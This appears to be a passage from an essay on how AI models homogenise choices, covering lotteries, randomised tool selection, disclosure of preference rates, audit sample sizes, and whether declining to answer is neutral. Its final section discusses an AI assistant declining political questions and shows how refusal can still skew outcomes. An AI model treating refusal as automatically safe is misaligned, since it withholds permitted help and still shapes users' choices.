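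In one of their simulations, a partial lottery like this lowered expected utility, a measure of how well the places were used, by 2%. When there were at least three institutions, the share of people rejected by all of them also fell by more than 20%. The researchers then used Swiss unemployment records to test how well different methods directed help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The standard method was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. With one type of model, randomising among people on whom retrained versions of the model disagreed lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

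They don't recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court has to judge each defendant on the evidence, so randomising verdicts would be unjust. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose everywhere. If they are right, that removes one reason for lotteries but not the argument from fairness.

Randomising an agent's choice of software would reduce the shared push towards one product and keep more products in use, which would help people find out which ones work best. This reason differs from Broome's, because a database has no claim to fair treatment in his sense. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) similarly advises developers of machine-learning systems to prefer an arbitrary option to the conventional one when they have no particular reason for a design choice. Programs that use 42 as a random seed are a harmless example of following convention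 instead. But the draw has to happen separately for each user, because if a company picks one database at random and installs it for everyone, the preference is as uniform as before.

Choosing between tools with equal odds can also skew the outcome. If informed programmers would choose tool A 80% of the time and tool B 20%, an agent that gives each tool equal odds lowers A's share to 50%. To preserve the original split, the agent would have to pick A 80% of the time, and its developer would need to know what users would have chosen without it. The developer also has to decide which options are good enough to include, so MongoDB could still be left out. Two colleagues who make the same request might also get incompatible tools. The software, rather than the model, should make the random choice, because models asked to choose at random still tend to pick what they prefer.

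Randomness can also hurt a group's work. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated research teams that each made a series of yes-or-no decisions about their methods. Some decisions worked well only in combination with others. The study compared three versions of an AI that could advise on part of the series.

- A uniform version gave every team the same best practice. This helped only if the decisions it advised on were largely independent of the rest and teams relied on it moderately.
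- A randomised version picked from several of the best solutions. It was useful only for the same kind of problem.
- A personalised version took each team's other decisions into account, and it helped with a wider range of problems.

Suppose method X suits laboratories with large samples and method Y suits those with small ones. Recommending X to everyone gives the small-sample laboratories the wrong method, and choosing at random gives half of all laboratories the wrong one. Only advice that depends on sample size suits both groups. Fazelpour and colleagues add that real personalisation would require scientists to write down much that they currently don't, such as how a team organises its work.

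### Showing alternatives and disclosing leans

A model may have less influence if it shows users several options instead of choosing for them. In Matz and colleagues' second study, people chose films, books or podcasts from lists sorted either randomly, by a generic version of ChatGPT or by a personalised one. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. When the generic agent made the choices itself, they were far more popular than the ones people made. This is some evidence that sorting a complete list influences people much less than choosing on their behalf.

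But most programmers don't want to browse databases the way people may enjoy browsing films. If a project involves 20 open choices and the programmer spends three minutes considering each, listing alternatives adds an hour of work. A sensible compromise might be to list alternatives only for choices that are hard to reverse, such as the database, and not for variable names. A short list would still reflect the model's preferences, because the model selects what goes on it.

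Disclosure takes less of the user's time. At present, AI advice seldom comes with a notice that the model has a preference. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that labelling all AI-generated content might make readers more critical, but they want more research on how labels affect trust. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, however, warnings did not reduce the effect. A label that only identifies a text as AI-generated also doesn't show which way the text leans.

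A more useful disclosure would give a rate, for example that the agent picks PostgreSQL in 58% of projects where the user names no database. This could backfire, because some users might take a high rate as a sign of quality. The rate would help researchers and rival companies more, since they could compare it with what programmers choose for themselves.

### Auditing the total

An auditor can find a uniform lean by repeating the same kind of open request, as the Dutch regulator did with voting advice, but smaller leans take more answers to detect. Suppose a fair model would pick each of two options half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a model that picks one of them 60% of the time, an auditor needs about 200 answers. If the model picks it 51% of the time, she needs about 20,000. Short answers cost little to produce, but she would have to repeat the test for different kinds of task,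 wordings and each new version of the model. For agents that build whole applications, 20,000 trials could be expensive.

A company could also measure uptake by comparing what its users kept with what similar users chose for themselves, but this would mean analysing private conversations and projects.

The auditor must also decide what counts as a fair result. In the audit of Grok, the researchers compared how it treated posts on opposite sides, so they didn't have to decide who was right about abortion. Running shoes don't have two opposing sides, so the auditor needs another benchmark, such as worldwide sales, sales in the user's country or expert ratings, and each could lead to a different conclusion.

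Correcting a model's total effect on a market can also make the company's influence deliberate. Suppose a company decides that PostgreSQL should have no more than half the market and adjusts its model every month to reach that target. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the company would now be pursuing a market share, because it would adjust the model differently if its current adjustments stopped working. The company could avoid this by correcting how the model chooses, for instance by making it consider more databases, and leaving the market share to users. Someone at the company would still have to decide which databases the model should consider.

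### Whether declining to choose is neutral

If a developer tries to avoid all these problems by having the model take no side, the model can still affect the total, because declining millions of requests is also a uniform policy. Suppose 100,000 undecided voters ask an assistant which of two parties suits them, and with good advice they would split evenly. If the assistant declines to answer, more of them may choose the party they have heard more about. If they split 60,000 to 40,000, the refusal has given the better-known party a lead of 20,000 votes.

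Askell and Carlsmith accept part of this objection. Their constitution says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is a form of dishonesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". They also admit that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". On political questions, it asks for several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Anthropic and its model must therefore judge where consensus exists, and any error in that judgement would be repeated across many conversations.

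Declining still differs from recommending the same party to everyone, because voters who get no answer turn to friends, newspapers, voting guides and their own reading, which lean in different directions. Some of their influence will cancel out, as it did with the thousand independent advisers. Declining has a large effect on the total only if most people fall back on the same thing, such as the best-known party or the product at the top of a search page.
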